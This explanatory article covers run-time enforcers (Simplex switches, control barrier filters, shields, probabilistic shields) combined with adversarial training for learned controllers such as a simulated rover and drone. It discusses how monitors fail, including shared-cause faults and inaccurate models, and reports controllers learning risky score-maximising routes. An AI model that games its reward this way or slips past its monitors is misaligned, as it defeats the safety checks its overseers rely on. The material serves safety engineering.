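# Combining run-time enforcement with robust training to contain unintended behaviour in AI components

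## What run-time enforcement and robust training each do

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle or a language model that issues commands to a computer. Such components sometimes do things their developers did not intend, and engineers have two broad ways of containing this. In robust training, developers train the component so that its behaviour stays acceptable under disturbed, unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Run-time enforcement leaves the component unchanged and places a separate mechanism, the enforcer, between it and the world. While the system runs, the enforcer checks each action the component proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. Combining the two methods is complicated because each changes the conditions under which the other works.

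### A rover, and two ways it goes wrong

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) simulated a small rover that has to reach a target without hitting any of 12 round obstacles. The rover is a disc with a radius of 10 cm and a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. It has 32 distance sensors around its rim, each with a range of two metres. Ten times a second, a neural network takes the rover's position, heading, speed and sensor readings and outputs two accelerations.

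The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training. Phan and colleagues report that the network generalised "well (but not perfectly)" to random layouts it had never met, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Presumably some of what it had learned about driving held only for the training layout.

Unintended behaviour can also come from the score that guides training. The rover earns 10,000 points for reaching the target and loses 20,000 for any action that would leave it unable to brake in time. Every other step deducts 1 point plus 20 for each metre still to go. Suppose a designer had instead set the large penalty at 500 points and let the run continue afterwards. Three metres from the target, each step deducts 61 points, so a detour of ten extra steps would deduct about 610. A network that correctly maximised its score would then cut dangerously close to an obstacle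 once rather than take the detour.

Penalising unsafe behaviour during training may not be enough to prevent it. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind and deducted points for crashes. The drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building. Drones trained with an enforcer that allowed a small risk ended up scoring higher, so the problem lay partly in the learning and not only in the reward.

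### The enforcement loop

Without an enforcer, the loop is short: the component receives an observation, chooses an action, the system executes it, and a new observation arrives. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the enforcer as a function inserted before execution. It takes the current state $x$ and the desired input $u_{\text{des}}$ and returns the actual input $u_{\text{act}}$. Its first job is to keep the system within its safety constraints. Subject to that, it should keep $u_{\text{act}}$ as close as possible to $u_{\text{des}}$. In the simplest design,

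$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the monitor accepts } u_{\text{des}} \text{ in state } x,\\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The monitor is the part of the enforcer that checks whether a proposed action is acceptable. The backup controller is a simpler controller that supplies $u_{\text{b}}$, or takes over entirely, when the monitor rejects an action. An intervention occurs each time the enforcer blocks or changes a proposed action.

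The rover's backup controller starts by braking as hard as it can, at 1.6 metres per second squared, so from speed $v$ the rover needs $v^2/3.2$ metres to stop. The monitor simulates the proposed acceleration one step ahead. It accepts the proposal if the shortest sensor reading would still be at least

$$0.2 + \frac{v^2}{3.2} + 0.01 \text{ metres.}$$

The first term is the clearance the rover must keep, the second is the braking distance, and the last centimetre allows for any part of an obstacle that sticks out undetected between two neighbouring sensors. The threshold is 41 cm at full speed and 26 cm at half speed. If the network proposes an action that would bring the rover to 40 cm from an obstacle at full speed, the action never reaches the wheels and the rover brakes. The backup controller then picks a safe heading at random, turns the rover, and drives on. The network regains control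 once the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away, which is far enough to stop the two controllers from repeatedly swapping.

The states that pass the monitor's test make up the rover's recoverable region, the states from which this backup controller can keep it safe. The safe region is larger and contains every state from which some available action can keep the system safe from then on. A rover too close to an obstacle to brake may still have room to swerve, so it can be outside the recoverable region but inside the safe one. A system can also be unharmed for the moment but outside the safe region, like Hobbs and colleagues' example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

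### Some reinforcement learning

The rover's network learned by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. At each step the learner takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending. In the rover's tests, an episode ended when the rover reached the target, when the network proposed an action outside the recoverable region, or after 500 steps.

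The learner has to try actions, including bad ones, to find out what they do. Developers can penalise the bad ones, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that even a trained policy acting on its best knowledge may choose an unsafe action.

On-policy methods learn from actions that the current policy chose. If an enforcer replaces an action and an on-policy method records the replacement as the policy's own, the method learns from false data. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions that came from elsewhere, such as an older version of the policy or a human driver. The rover's network used an off-policy method with a pool of up to a million recorded steps.

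### Where the two lines of work came from

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for conventional factory control software, which managers were afraid to update. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who turned down a process improvement already demonstrated on a pilot plant, because the last change to the code had stopped production. Running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem, because the vote cancels an upgrade made to only a minority of the copies, while a bug in an upgrade made to the majority causes the system to fail.

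The solution was to let controllers produce different outputs, provided that both met the same safety requirements, and to keep a trusted one ready to hold the system in a safe state. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer must keep balanced upright. Audience members could rewrite the controller while it ran and insert any bug, and their changes could improve control of the pendulum but not worsen it. Crenshaw (2008) later described Simplex more generally as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

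Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) developed a similar idea in computer security. It worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation. One example forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor can enforce this rule with a machine that has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The second state has no permitted move for a send, so the monitor halts the program before it can send a message.

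Schneider proved that monitors that only watch a system and stop it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Nobody waits more than an hour for the printer" is a safety property, but "nobody waits forever" is not, because however long someone has waited, the printer may still come free. Similarly, such a monitor can hold a rover to "never hit an obstacle", but not to "arrive eventually".

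Halting is a poor response for a machine that has to keep producing outputs. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) consider a traffic-light controller too complicated to verify. It must obey three rules: the two roads never both have green, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red before green passes from one road to the other. Their shield corrects a bad output immediately. Leaving every light red forever would satisfy all three rules, so they also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield may change the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. An algorithm builds the shield from the rules alone, without analysing the controller, by solving a game in which the environment is the opponent.

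Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects the action it chooses, both during training and in use. They stress that a shield has to plan ahead. A car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge, so the shield needs at least a coarse model of how the world responds to actions.

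The best-known robust training method is adversarial training, which came out of image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues soon proposed adding such pictures to the training data. Later versions search at each stage of training for the small disturbance that causes the most error, and train the network to withstand it. Researchers have since applied the idea to controllers, where the disturbance may be a shove or sensor noise.

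### What each leaves uncovered

Robust training lowers the rate of failure but guarantees nothing about the failures that remain. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, survey ways of making learned systems more robust and conclude that none gives a strict guarantee, or even a probabilistic one. One reason is that a training set cannot replace a specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that this is because a specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases, while a training set is a finite list in which the dangerous cases are often rare. No one can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers turned to learning.

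Conditions also change after training. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), traditional learning algorithms assume a fixed distribution of inputs and fail when it shifts. Training a single model to withstand every shift can make it so conservative that it performs badly. According to the same report, methods for proving a trained network safe are orders of magnitude behind the perception models now in use. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) describes deep reinforcement learning as vulnerable to occasional catastrophic failures without additional safeguards.

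After training the rover's network for five million steps, Phan and colleagues ran it alone from 1,000 random starting points in its familiar field. In 100 of those runs, it proposed an action from which the backup controller could not have recovered.

An enforcer can guarantee compliance only with the rule it was built to enforce. In another 35 of those 1,000 runs, the rover broke no rule but failed to reach the target in time. An enforcer that checks braking distance does not detect that kind of failure.

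The guarantee also holds only if the enforcer's model of the world is accurate. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield will not keep the system out of a dangerous state that the model wrongly marks as harmless, and that no shield can make a vision system classify an object correctly. The rover's monitor is reliable only if its simulation of the next step is right, the sensors report true distances, and nothing sticks out more than a centimetre between them. On an icy floor, which the experiment did not include, the rover would need more than 20 cm to stop from full speed, and the monitor would approve actions it should block.

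These gaps differ enough that pairing the two makes sense. Salay and Czarnecki sort the methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, by how they deal with faults. Some prevent faults, others find and repair them, and fault-tolerance methods accept that faults will occur and stop them from causing failures. Neural networks cause the most trouble for finding and repairing faults. By their weighted count, only about a quarter of the standard's verification methods still apply to a component whose inner workings people cannot interpret, even when a full specification exists. Developers therefore have to rely more on preventing faults, for example through robust training, and on tolerating them, for example through enforcement.

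Enforcement is attractive in practice because it does not depend on how the component works internally. Hobbs and colleagues observe that engineers do not have to re-verify the enforcer each time the component is retrained. They also warn that an enforcer is no substitute for some confidence in the component itself.

One reason for that warning is the time lost to takeovers. Phan and colleagues ran the rover with its enforcer from 10,000 starting points, retraining the network whenever the backup controller was in charge. The backup controller took over in 456 runs and held control for 70,974 steps, or about 156 steps per affected run. An ordinary run lasts around 140 steps, so one takeover could take as long as a whole trip. When tested alone again after retraining, the network proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs out of 1,000, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from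 865. Better training reduced the need for the enforcer, but 8 in 1,000 is still far too many for a machine that works near people.

The rover's network improved because its training penalised the proposals that the monitor rejected. If the enforcer had corrected bad actions without affecting the reward, training would have done little to discourage them. A component trained that way may develop dependence, meaning that it behaves acceptably only while its enforcer is active. How to train a component with an enforcer present is therefore a design question, and the answer may depend on whether the enforcer will be permanent.

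Enforcers also fail. A monitor can run out of time before it reaches a verdict, and its designers must choose in advance what happens then. The system can fail closed, by blocking the action or falling back to a safe one, or fail open, by letting the action through. A rover can easily fail closed by stopping, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs a fallback such as flying in a safe circle.

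The protection the pair provides is also hard to estimate. Suppose the network proposes an unrecoverable action in 8 runs out of 1,000, and the monitor misses one such action in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 8 bad runs in 100,000, but this holds only if the monitor is no more likely to miss when the network goes wrong. If a rover's sensor fails to detect an obstacle, it reads two metres, as it would over open ground. The network steers towards the apparent gap, and the monitor approves because it uses the same reading. This is a shared-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both the learned component and the enforcer. The more common such failures are, the less informative the multiplied figure is.

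## Building an enforcer: the rule, the safe region and the correction

Designing an enforcer starts with a rule precise enough for a program to check while the system runs. The rule alone is rarely enough, because a machine with momentum can become unable to avoid breaking the rule before it actually breaks it. The designer therefore also has to work out which states still allow the system to obey the rule, and what the enforcer should do when the learned component proposes an action that would take the system out of those states.

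### Stating the rule

Designers usually define a rule by the traces it allows, where a trace is a step-by-step record of what the system observed and did. Alshiekh and colleagues give two examples of safety properties. A monitor can check the first, "the level of the water tank never falls below 1 litre", from the current level alone. The second is "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", which requires the monitor to store when the valve last moved. Designers can write both in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "next", and software then translates the formula into a state machine that tracks the system as it runs.

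Schneider proved that monitors can enforce only safety properties if all they can do is halt the system. Later researchers gave enforcers more powers. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes edit automata, which can suppress some actions and insert others, and which can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Insertion suits rules that require something to happen, according to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018). If a program must log out before it ends, an enforcer can insert the missing log-out. Edit automata with finite memory can still enforce only some of the rules that a finite-state machine can express, as *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) points out. The extra powers also help less in a physical system. An enforcer can insert a command to a rover's motors but not the rover's arrival at the target,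 so the designs below all enforce safety properties.

An enforcer must be sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule. It is transparent if it leaves an action unchanged whenever the run so far, extended by that action, still obeys the rule. An enforcer that held every traffic light at red would be sound but not transparent. For systems that run in real time, *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the enforcer respond to each command at once and not take back anything it has already output.

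Their example is a car with a faulty cruise controller, which must stay more than 10 metres behind a car driving at a constant 50 km/h. It starts 95 metres back at 36 km/h, and without an enforcer the controller's commands eventually bring it too close. The enforcer works from a set of driving modes and permits acceleration only when the gap is at least 100 metres. When the controller sends a command to accelerate after 1 second, the enforcer delays it until 1.29 seconds, when the gap reaches 100 metres. At 5.22 seconds the gap shrinks below 100 metres again, and because the controller has sent nothing, the enforcer inserts a command to hold speed. It suppresses another command to accelerate at 9 seconds and inserts a deceleration at 10.67 seconds. Its average response time was 4.67 milliseconds.

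The enforcer here applied a stricter rule than "stay more than 10 metres away". At 95 metres the car was moving more slowly than the one in front, so accelerating briefly would have done no harm. An enforcer can therefore be transparent with respect to its rule even when that rule is overcautious.

Some strictness is unavoidable, though. Sarwar and colleagues show that an enforcer exists only if every acceptable state has at least one action that leads to another acceptable state. The plain 10-metre rule does not meet this condition. A car 11 metres behind and closing at 20 metres per second has not yet broken the rule, but no command can prevent it from doing so. The designer has to remove such states from the acceptable set before building anything else.

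### Computing the safe region

In principle the removal is a simple loop that starts with every state that does not itself break the rule. Each pass deletes the states from which no action is sure to keep the system among the remaining states, whatever the environment does. Those deletions may leave other states without such an action, so the loop repeats until a pass deletes nothing. The remaining states are the safe region.

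For simple systems a formula replaces the loop. Hobbs and colleagues take a car driving towards a wall at speed $v$, at distance $D$, with a maximum deceleration of one unit. It needs $v^2/2$ to stop, so the safe region is the set of states where

$$2D - v^2 \ge 0.$$

In states with $D > 0$ that fail this test, the car has not crashed but will. An enforcer that checks only for rule-breaking cannot prevent the crash. Könighofer and colleagues observe that much of the older work on run-time enforcement has this weakness, because its enforcers change a system's behaviour only when the trace is about to violate the rule.

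The rover of Phan and colleagues shows why the timing matters. At its full speed of 0.8 metres per second, the monitor requires a distance reading of at least 0.41 metres: 0.2 for braking, 0.2 for clearance and 0.01 for the gaps between sensors. Suppose the rover is heading straight for an obstacle at full speed with a reading of 0.45 metres, and the network proposes to hold speed. The rover would cover 0.08 metres in the next 0.1-second step, reducing the reading to 0.37 metres, which is below the minimum. The monitor therefore rejects the proposal, and the rover brakes and stops with a reading of 0.25 metres.

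A monitor that tested only the current state would accept 0.45, because it exceeds 0.41. It would react one step later, at 0.37, and the rover would stop at 0.17, inside the required clearance. A monitor that ignored braking distance and rejected only steps that would bring the reading below 0.21 would approve the steps to 0.37, 0.29 and 0.21 before braking. The rover would then stop with a reading of only 1 centimetre, which is as far as an undetected part of the obstacle may stick out.

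As an alternative to simulating one step, Phan and colleagues also suggest shrinking the recoverable region in advance by the furthest the system can move in a step, and rejecting every proposal made while the system is outside the smaller region. If the system's response is uncertain, the monitor can compute all the states the system might reach in one step and require every one to be recoverable.

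The safe region is harder to find for most systems than for a braking rover. Engineers can divide the state space into a grid and solve for the region numerically. They can also search for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling under a given controller, so if it starts below some level, it stays below that level. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such methods do not generally scale to complex systems with many variables, and that the regions they find may be far smaller than the true one. Könighofer and colleagues note that for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, computing the most permissive enforcer is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case.

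Designers often avoid the problem by starting from a small set of states that are obviously safe, such as a parked vehicle, a circling aircraft or a spacecraft drifting in an orbit that stays clear of its neighbours. Any state from which a known manoeuvre safely reaches this set is also safe, so the designer can add such states to form a larger safe region.

### Switching to a backup

The rover uses a Simplex switch, which hands control to a backup controller whenever a proposed action would take the rover out of the recoverable region. Suppose the system starts in that region. The monitor accepts a proposal only if the predicted next state is also in the region. If the monitor rejects the proposal, the backup controller acts and, by definition, keeps the system in the region. The system therefore never leaves. This holds however the learned component chooses its actions, as long as the prediction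 is accurate and the backup controller works as specified.

The size of the safe region depends on the backup. Designers can enlarge the region by adding manoeuvres such as swerving, and Hobbs and colleagues cite an aircraft system for avoiding mid-air collisions that evaluates nine. But backups for different rules can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, separate backups may require different manoeuvres. One approach deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may avoid the ground but still leave its permitted area. A single backup designed for both rules can do better, but it requires considerably more resources.

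The switch is also abrupt. Near the boundary, the system may alternate rapidly between the two controllers. This chatter wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A stricter condition for returning control, like the rover's, reduces chatter, but how and when to return control to the learned component is also a question about its training.

### Changing the action as little as possible

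A control barrier function replaces the abrupt switch with a limit that tightens gradually. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the region to be protected and zero on its boundary. The filter then allows only inputs $u$ for which

$$\dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far inside the region $\alpha(h)$ is large and $h$ may fall quickly. On the boundary $\alpha(h)$ is zero, so $h$ may not fall at all and the system cannot cross.

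Many inputs may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one nearest to the proposal:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $U$ is the set of inputs the actuators can deliver. In many machines the input enters the equations of motion linearly, as a force or an acceleration does, so the condition is linear in $u$. Minimising a squared distance under linear conditions is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers can solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, used such programs for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

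Phan and colleagues did not build a barrier filter, but their rover's numbers show how one would behave. Let $d$ be the distance to an obstacle straight ahead and $a$ the acceleration. Take $h = d - 0.21 - v^2/3.2$, which is positive inside the recoverable region. As the rover drives forward, $d$ falls at rate $v$, and the rate of change works out as $\dot h = -v(1 + a/1.6)$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the condition becomes

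$$a \le 1.6\left(\frac{2h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At full speed and 81 centimetres from the obstacle, the limit is zero, so the rover may hold its speed but not increase it. If it were still at full speed closer in, it would have to brake at half strength at 61 centimetres, 90% strength at 45 centimetres and full strength at 41 centimetres. The Simplex switch would do nothing until the rover was within 49 centimetres and then brake as hard as possible. The barrier filter is gentler but interferes earlier. Replacing $2h$ with $10h$ would delay its first effect to 49 centimetres as well, but make the braking afterwards much sharper.

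The hard part is choosing $h$. If the designer used distance alone, $h = d - 0.21$, its rate of change would be $-v$. This does not contain the acceleration, so the condition would place no limit on the input, and eventually no input could satisfy it. The version with braking distance works because full braking makes $\dot h$ zero, so an acceptable input always exists inside the region. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method restricted to affine functions, which are linear apart from a constant. These are easy to compute but have to be overly conservative to be safe.

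Even with a good $h$ for each rule, the quadratic program may have no solution when the rules conflict with one another or with the limits of the actuators. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives a region of states in which the program has a solution, along with tests that a designer can run in advance. Outside such special cases, Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready. This removes some of the method's appeal, since it was supposed to work without one.

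A barrier filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from completing its task. If the target lies directly behind an obstacle, the allowed input nearest to "forward" may be "stay here", and the rover may wait there indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, as well as endless loops and unbounded trajectories.

### Solving a game in advance

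When a system has a limited number of situations and actions, a computer can carry out the deletion loop exactly and store the result as a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. Once the valve has moved, it must stay in position for three seconds to limit wear. The learner must save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

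The construction combines two state machines. One tracks the rule, including how long ago the valve moved, and the other is a rough model of how the level can change. Together they form a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment chooses an observation that the model permits, and the system chooses whether the valve is open or closed. The system loses if the tank ever breaks a rule. Solving the game gives the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. This is the safe region for the finite model. At run time, the shield permits exactly those actions that are guaranteed to keep the game in this region.

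The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none out. A shield that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and a second later an overflow could be unavoidable because the rule would not yet allow the valve to close. When the tank is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes before it may open again.

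Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield is sound and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation that nothing could prevent afterwards. If the learner ranks its actions, the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one. The proof covers only environments that fit the model, because the game counts any observation outside the model as a win for the system. The guarantee therefore lapses if, say, a burst pipe drains the tank faster than the model allows.

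The main obstacle to computing a shield in advance is size, because the shield has to cover every reachable state. In large environments, it takes a long time to compute and requires enormous tables. Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative that analyses only the next few steps while the system runs. This method has no guaranteed upper limit on computing time, so it suits systems that can safely pause for an answer.

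### Simulating ahead

A predictive filter checks one simulated future at a time instead of using a map of the safe region. In Hobbs and colleagues' version, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would produce, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state for a fixed period. It accepts the action if the simulated path obeys the rule throughout and ends in the small set of obviously safe states. Otherwise it executes the backup manoeuvre from the current state. That manoeuvre is available because the filter checked it before accepting the previous action.

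The backup can be a plan computed at run time rather than a fixed manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues simulate a 50-kilogram spacecraft that has to stay at least half a kilometre from another. Its thrusters produce half a newton, so changing its speed by half a metre per second takes about 50 seconds, and a filter that looked only one step ahead would be useless. At each step, an optimiser starts from the state the proposed action would lead to and searches for a plan that obeys the rules and ends on a trajectory where the spacecraft can drift safely without thrust. If it finds one, the proposed action passes. If it fails, the spacecraft can follow the last plan that passed, so even an unverified planner can serve as the backup. Black-Box Simplex designs develop this idea further.

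A longer simulation lets the filter accept more states, because the backup has more time to reach safety, but it also gives small errors in the model or the sensors more time to grow. If the designer can find a larger set of safe end states, the simulation can be shorter. Computers simulate a path as a series of points, so the path might break the rule between two of them unless the designer adds a margin. Changing conditions are easier to handle with a simulation than with a precomputed region, since the designer only has to update the simulation.

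### What each design needs

Simplex switches and barrier filters can each use either a stored region or a simulation. Hobbs and colleagues compared all four combinations on the car approaching a wall, with a primary controller that always demanded full acceleration. The two switches behaved almost identically, going from full acceleration to full braking. The two barrier filters eased off gradually and stayed slightly further from the edge of the safe region. The choice between a stored region and a simulation had little effect on how the car moved, but it greatly changed what the designer had to supply.

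| Design | Work in advance | Work at each step | Backup | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | Recoverable region of the backup | Predict one step and test the result | Required, with proof that it keeps the system in the region | Abrupt |
| Barrier-function filter | A suitable function $h$ and equations linear in the input | Solve a small quadratic program | Optional in theory, advisable in practice | Smallest change, usually smooth |
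| Shield | A finite model and a solved game | Look up the safe actions | None beyond the solved game | Another action from a fixed list |
| Predictive filter | An accurate simulator and a set of safe end states | Simulate or optimise over many steps | Required, but the filter checks each plan as it goes | Abrupt, unless combined with a barrier function |

Every design in the table needs a model of how the system responds to actions. For a machine with few variables and well-understood physics, a stored region is usually the best choice, because the work at each step is small and predictable. As the number of variables grows, simulation becomes more practical, provided the computer can finish it in time. Shields suit problems with distinct choices and rules that depend on earlier events, such as the three-second rule for the valve.

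### Bounding the probability of a violation

Sometimes no action is free of risk. A shield that blocked every action with any chance of disaster would keep a delivery drone on the ground in gusty wind. Probabilistic shields instead compute the probability of staying safe after each action and block actions for which it falls below a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues report that one group applied such shields to 31 Atari games with 43 safety rules and obtained the safest game-playing agents then available.

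These shields check each action separately, but small risks add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a trip over three stretches of road. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.) The last stretch carries an unavoidable 10% risk of disaster. On each of the other two, the agent can go the safe way or take a shortcut with a 10% risk. If the limit for the whole trip is 20%, the agent can take one shortcut, for a total risk of $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, but not both, which would raise the risk to $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$. Whether the second shortcut is acceptable therefore depends on whether the agent took the first, and a shield based only on the current position may allow both.

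Memory solves that example but not the general problem, as Heck and colleagues prove. A shield is safe if it keeps every agent within the limit, and fully permissive if it never interferes with an agent that is already within the limit. When the rule is "never", a shield can be both. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state model in which no shield can be both.

An example with a 50% limit on risk shows how the proof works. A coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with a safe door and a bad door that always leads to disaster. An agent that would take the bad door in only one of the rooms has a 50% risk, which is within the limit. An agent that would take it in both is certain to meet disaster. Now suppose the coin sends the agent left and it reaches for the bad door. The shield has information only about this run, not about what the agent would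 have done on the right. If it blocks the door, it interferes with an agent that would take the bad door only on the left and so was within the limit. If it allows the door, it must block the bad door on the right to keep an agent that would take both within the limit, and this interferes with an agent that would take the bad door only on the right.

An optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken and intervenes only when the total exceeds a limit. It assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. This shield never blocks an agent that is within the limit, but it does not guarantee that the agent stays within it. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it has not observed. It does guarantee the limit, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no extra risk.

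Heck and colleagues therefore aim for saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any more behaviour. In the example with two rooms, one saturated shield permits the bad door on the left and another permits it on the right. Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many, so the designer has to choose. Their method starts from the strictest shield and works through a record of the agent's choices in different situations. It adds a choice to the permitted list only if the worst agent that the enlarged list allows would still be within the limit. The method also works while the system is running, provided the shield changes only between episodes. If the shield changed during an episode, the combined behaviour could exceed the limit even though each version of the shield was safe.

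All this assumes that the designer knows the probabilities. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) estimate the safe region from recorded data instead. They look for a set of states from which the system can stay in the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, and they shrink the estimate to allow for statistical error. The method assumes that a known list of features captures how the system behaves, and its guarantee requires separately collected data for each stage of the calculation. In practice it would be natural to reuse the same data to update the shield during operation, but Hashimoto and colleagues describe the result of doing so as a practical template rather than a guarantee.

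The guarantee also weakens over longer horizons. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, the chance of staying safe over 100 consecutive periods of $N$ steps could be as low as $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

### The cost of an overcautious enforcer

Unnecessary interventions can make the learned component nearly pointless. Heck and colleagues tested an agent in a slippery corridor with a pit, with the probability of falling in limited to 20%. The agent optimised only for reward, but its risk without a shield was 12.5%, already within the limit. A classical shield, which tolerates no avoidable risk, let through 2% of the agent's proposed actions. The shield that learned during operation let through 93.6%. When the limit was 10%, which the agent exceeded without a shield, that figure dropped to 20.4%. How much an enforcer interferes therefore depends on how the agent's unshielded risk compares with the limit,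 as well as on the quality of the enforcer.

The rover's monitor is overcautious because it uses the shortest sensor reading, whatever direction the rover is travelling in. This may not matter in an open field, but a rover driving parallel to a wall at full speed must keep 41 centimetres away, even though it is not heading towards the wall. Since the rover is 20 centimetres wide, it can drive at full speed only in corridors at least 1.02 metres wide, and it cannot use corridors narrower than 62 centimetres. A monitor that considered only the obstacles within reach of the rover's braking path would let the rover through narrower corridors, but would take more work to verify.

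People may also switch off an overcautious enforcer. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over an F-16 fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected pilots to turn the system off after a single false activation. Its requirements therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of "prevent collisions". To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that the system should take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to begin a recovery that would clear the ground. Pilots can also select a mode for low flying that has smaller safety buffers but gives less protection.

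## Training the learned component to fail less often

An enforcer intervenes less when the component proposes fewer unsafe actions. Developers can reduce these proposals before adding an enforcer, mainly by training the component under worse conditions than it will usually meet and by penalising unsafe behaviour.

### Training against the worst disturbance

Ordinary training adjusts a policy to do well on the observations it happens to receive. Adversarial training adjusts it to do well on the worst observations it could receive within some bound. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, $\delta_t$ for the disturbance added to the observation at step $t$, and $L$ for the expected loss over an episode, meaning penalties minus rewards. The objective is

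$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, \delta_0, \delta_1, \ldots).$$

The inner maximisation looks for the most damaging disturbances no larger than $\epsilon$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the policy to reduce the damage.

A simplified version of the rover illustrates one update. Suppose its policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$. The rover drives at full speed until the distance reading ahead falls to $\theta$, then brakes as hard as it can. It needs 20 cm to stop and must stay 20 cm clear of obstacles. Training so far has settled on $\theta = 42$ cm, so the rover stops 22 cm away (ignoring the time between readings). Now suppose the reading can be wrong by up to 5 cm.

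The update begins with a search for the worst error. A reading that is too short only makes the rover brake early. If the reading is 5 cm too long, the rover starts braking at a true distance of 37 cm and stops at 17 cm, which is 3 cm too close. Training then adjusts the policy against that error by raising $\theta$ a little, say to 43 cm, because a higher threshold reduces the penalty. The search then starts again, because the new policy may have a different weak point. When $\theta$ reaches 45 cm, the rover stops 20 cm away even with the worst error, so the updates end. However, with accurate sensors the rover now stops 25 cm away, which is further than it needs to.

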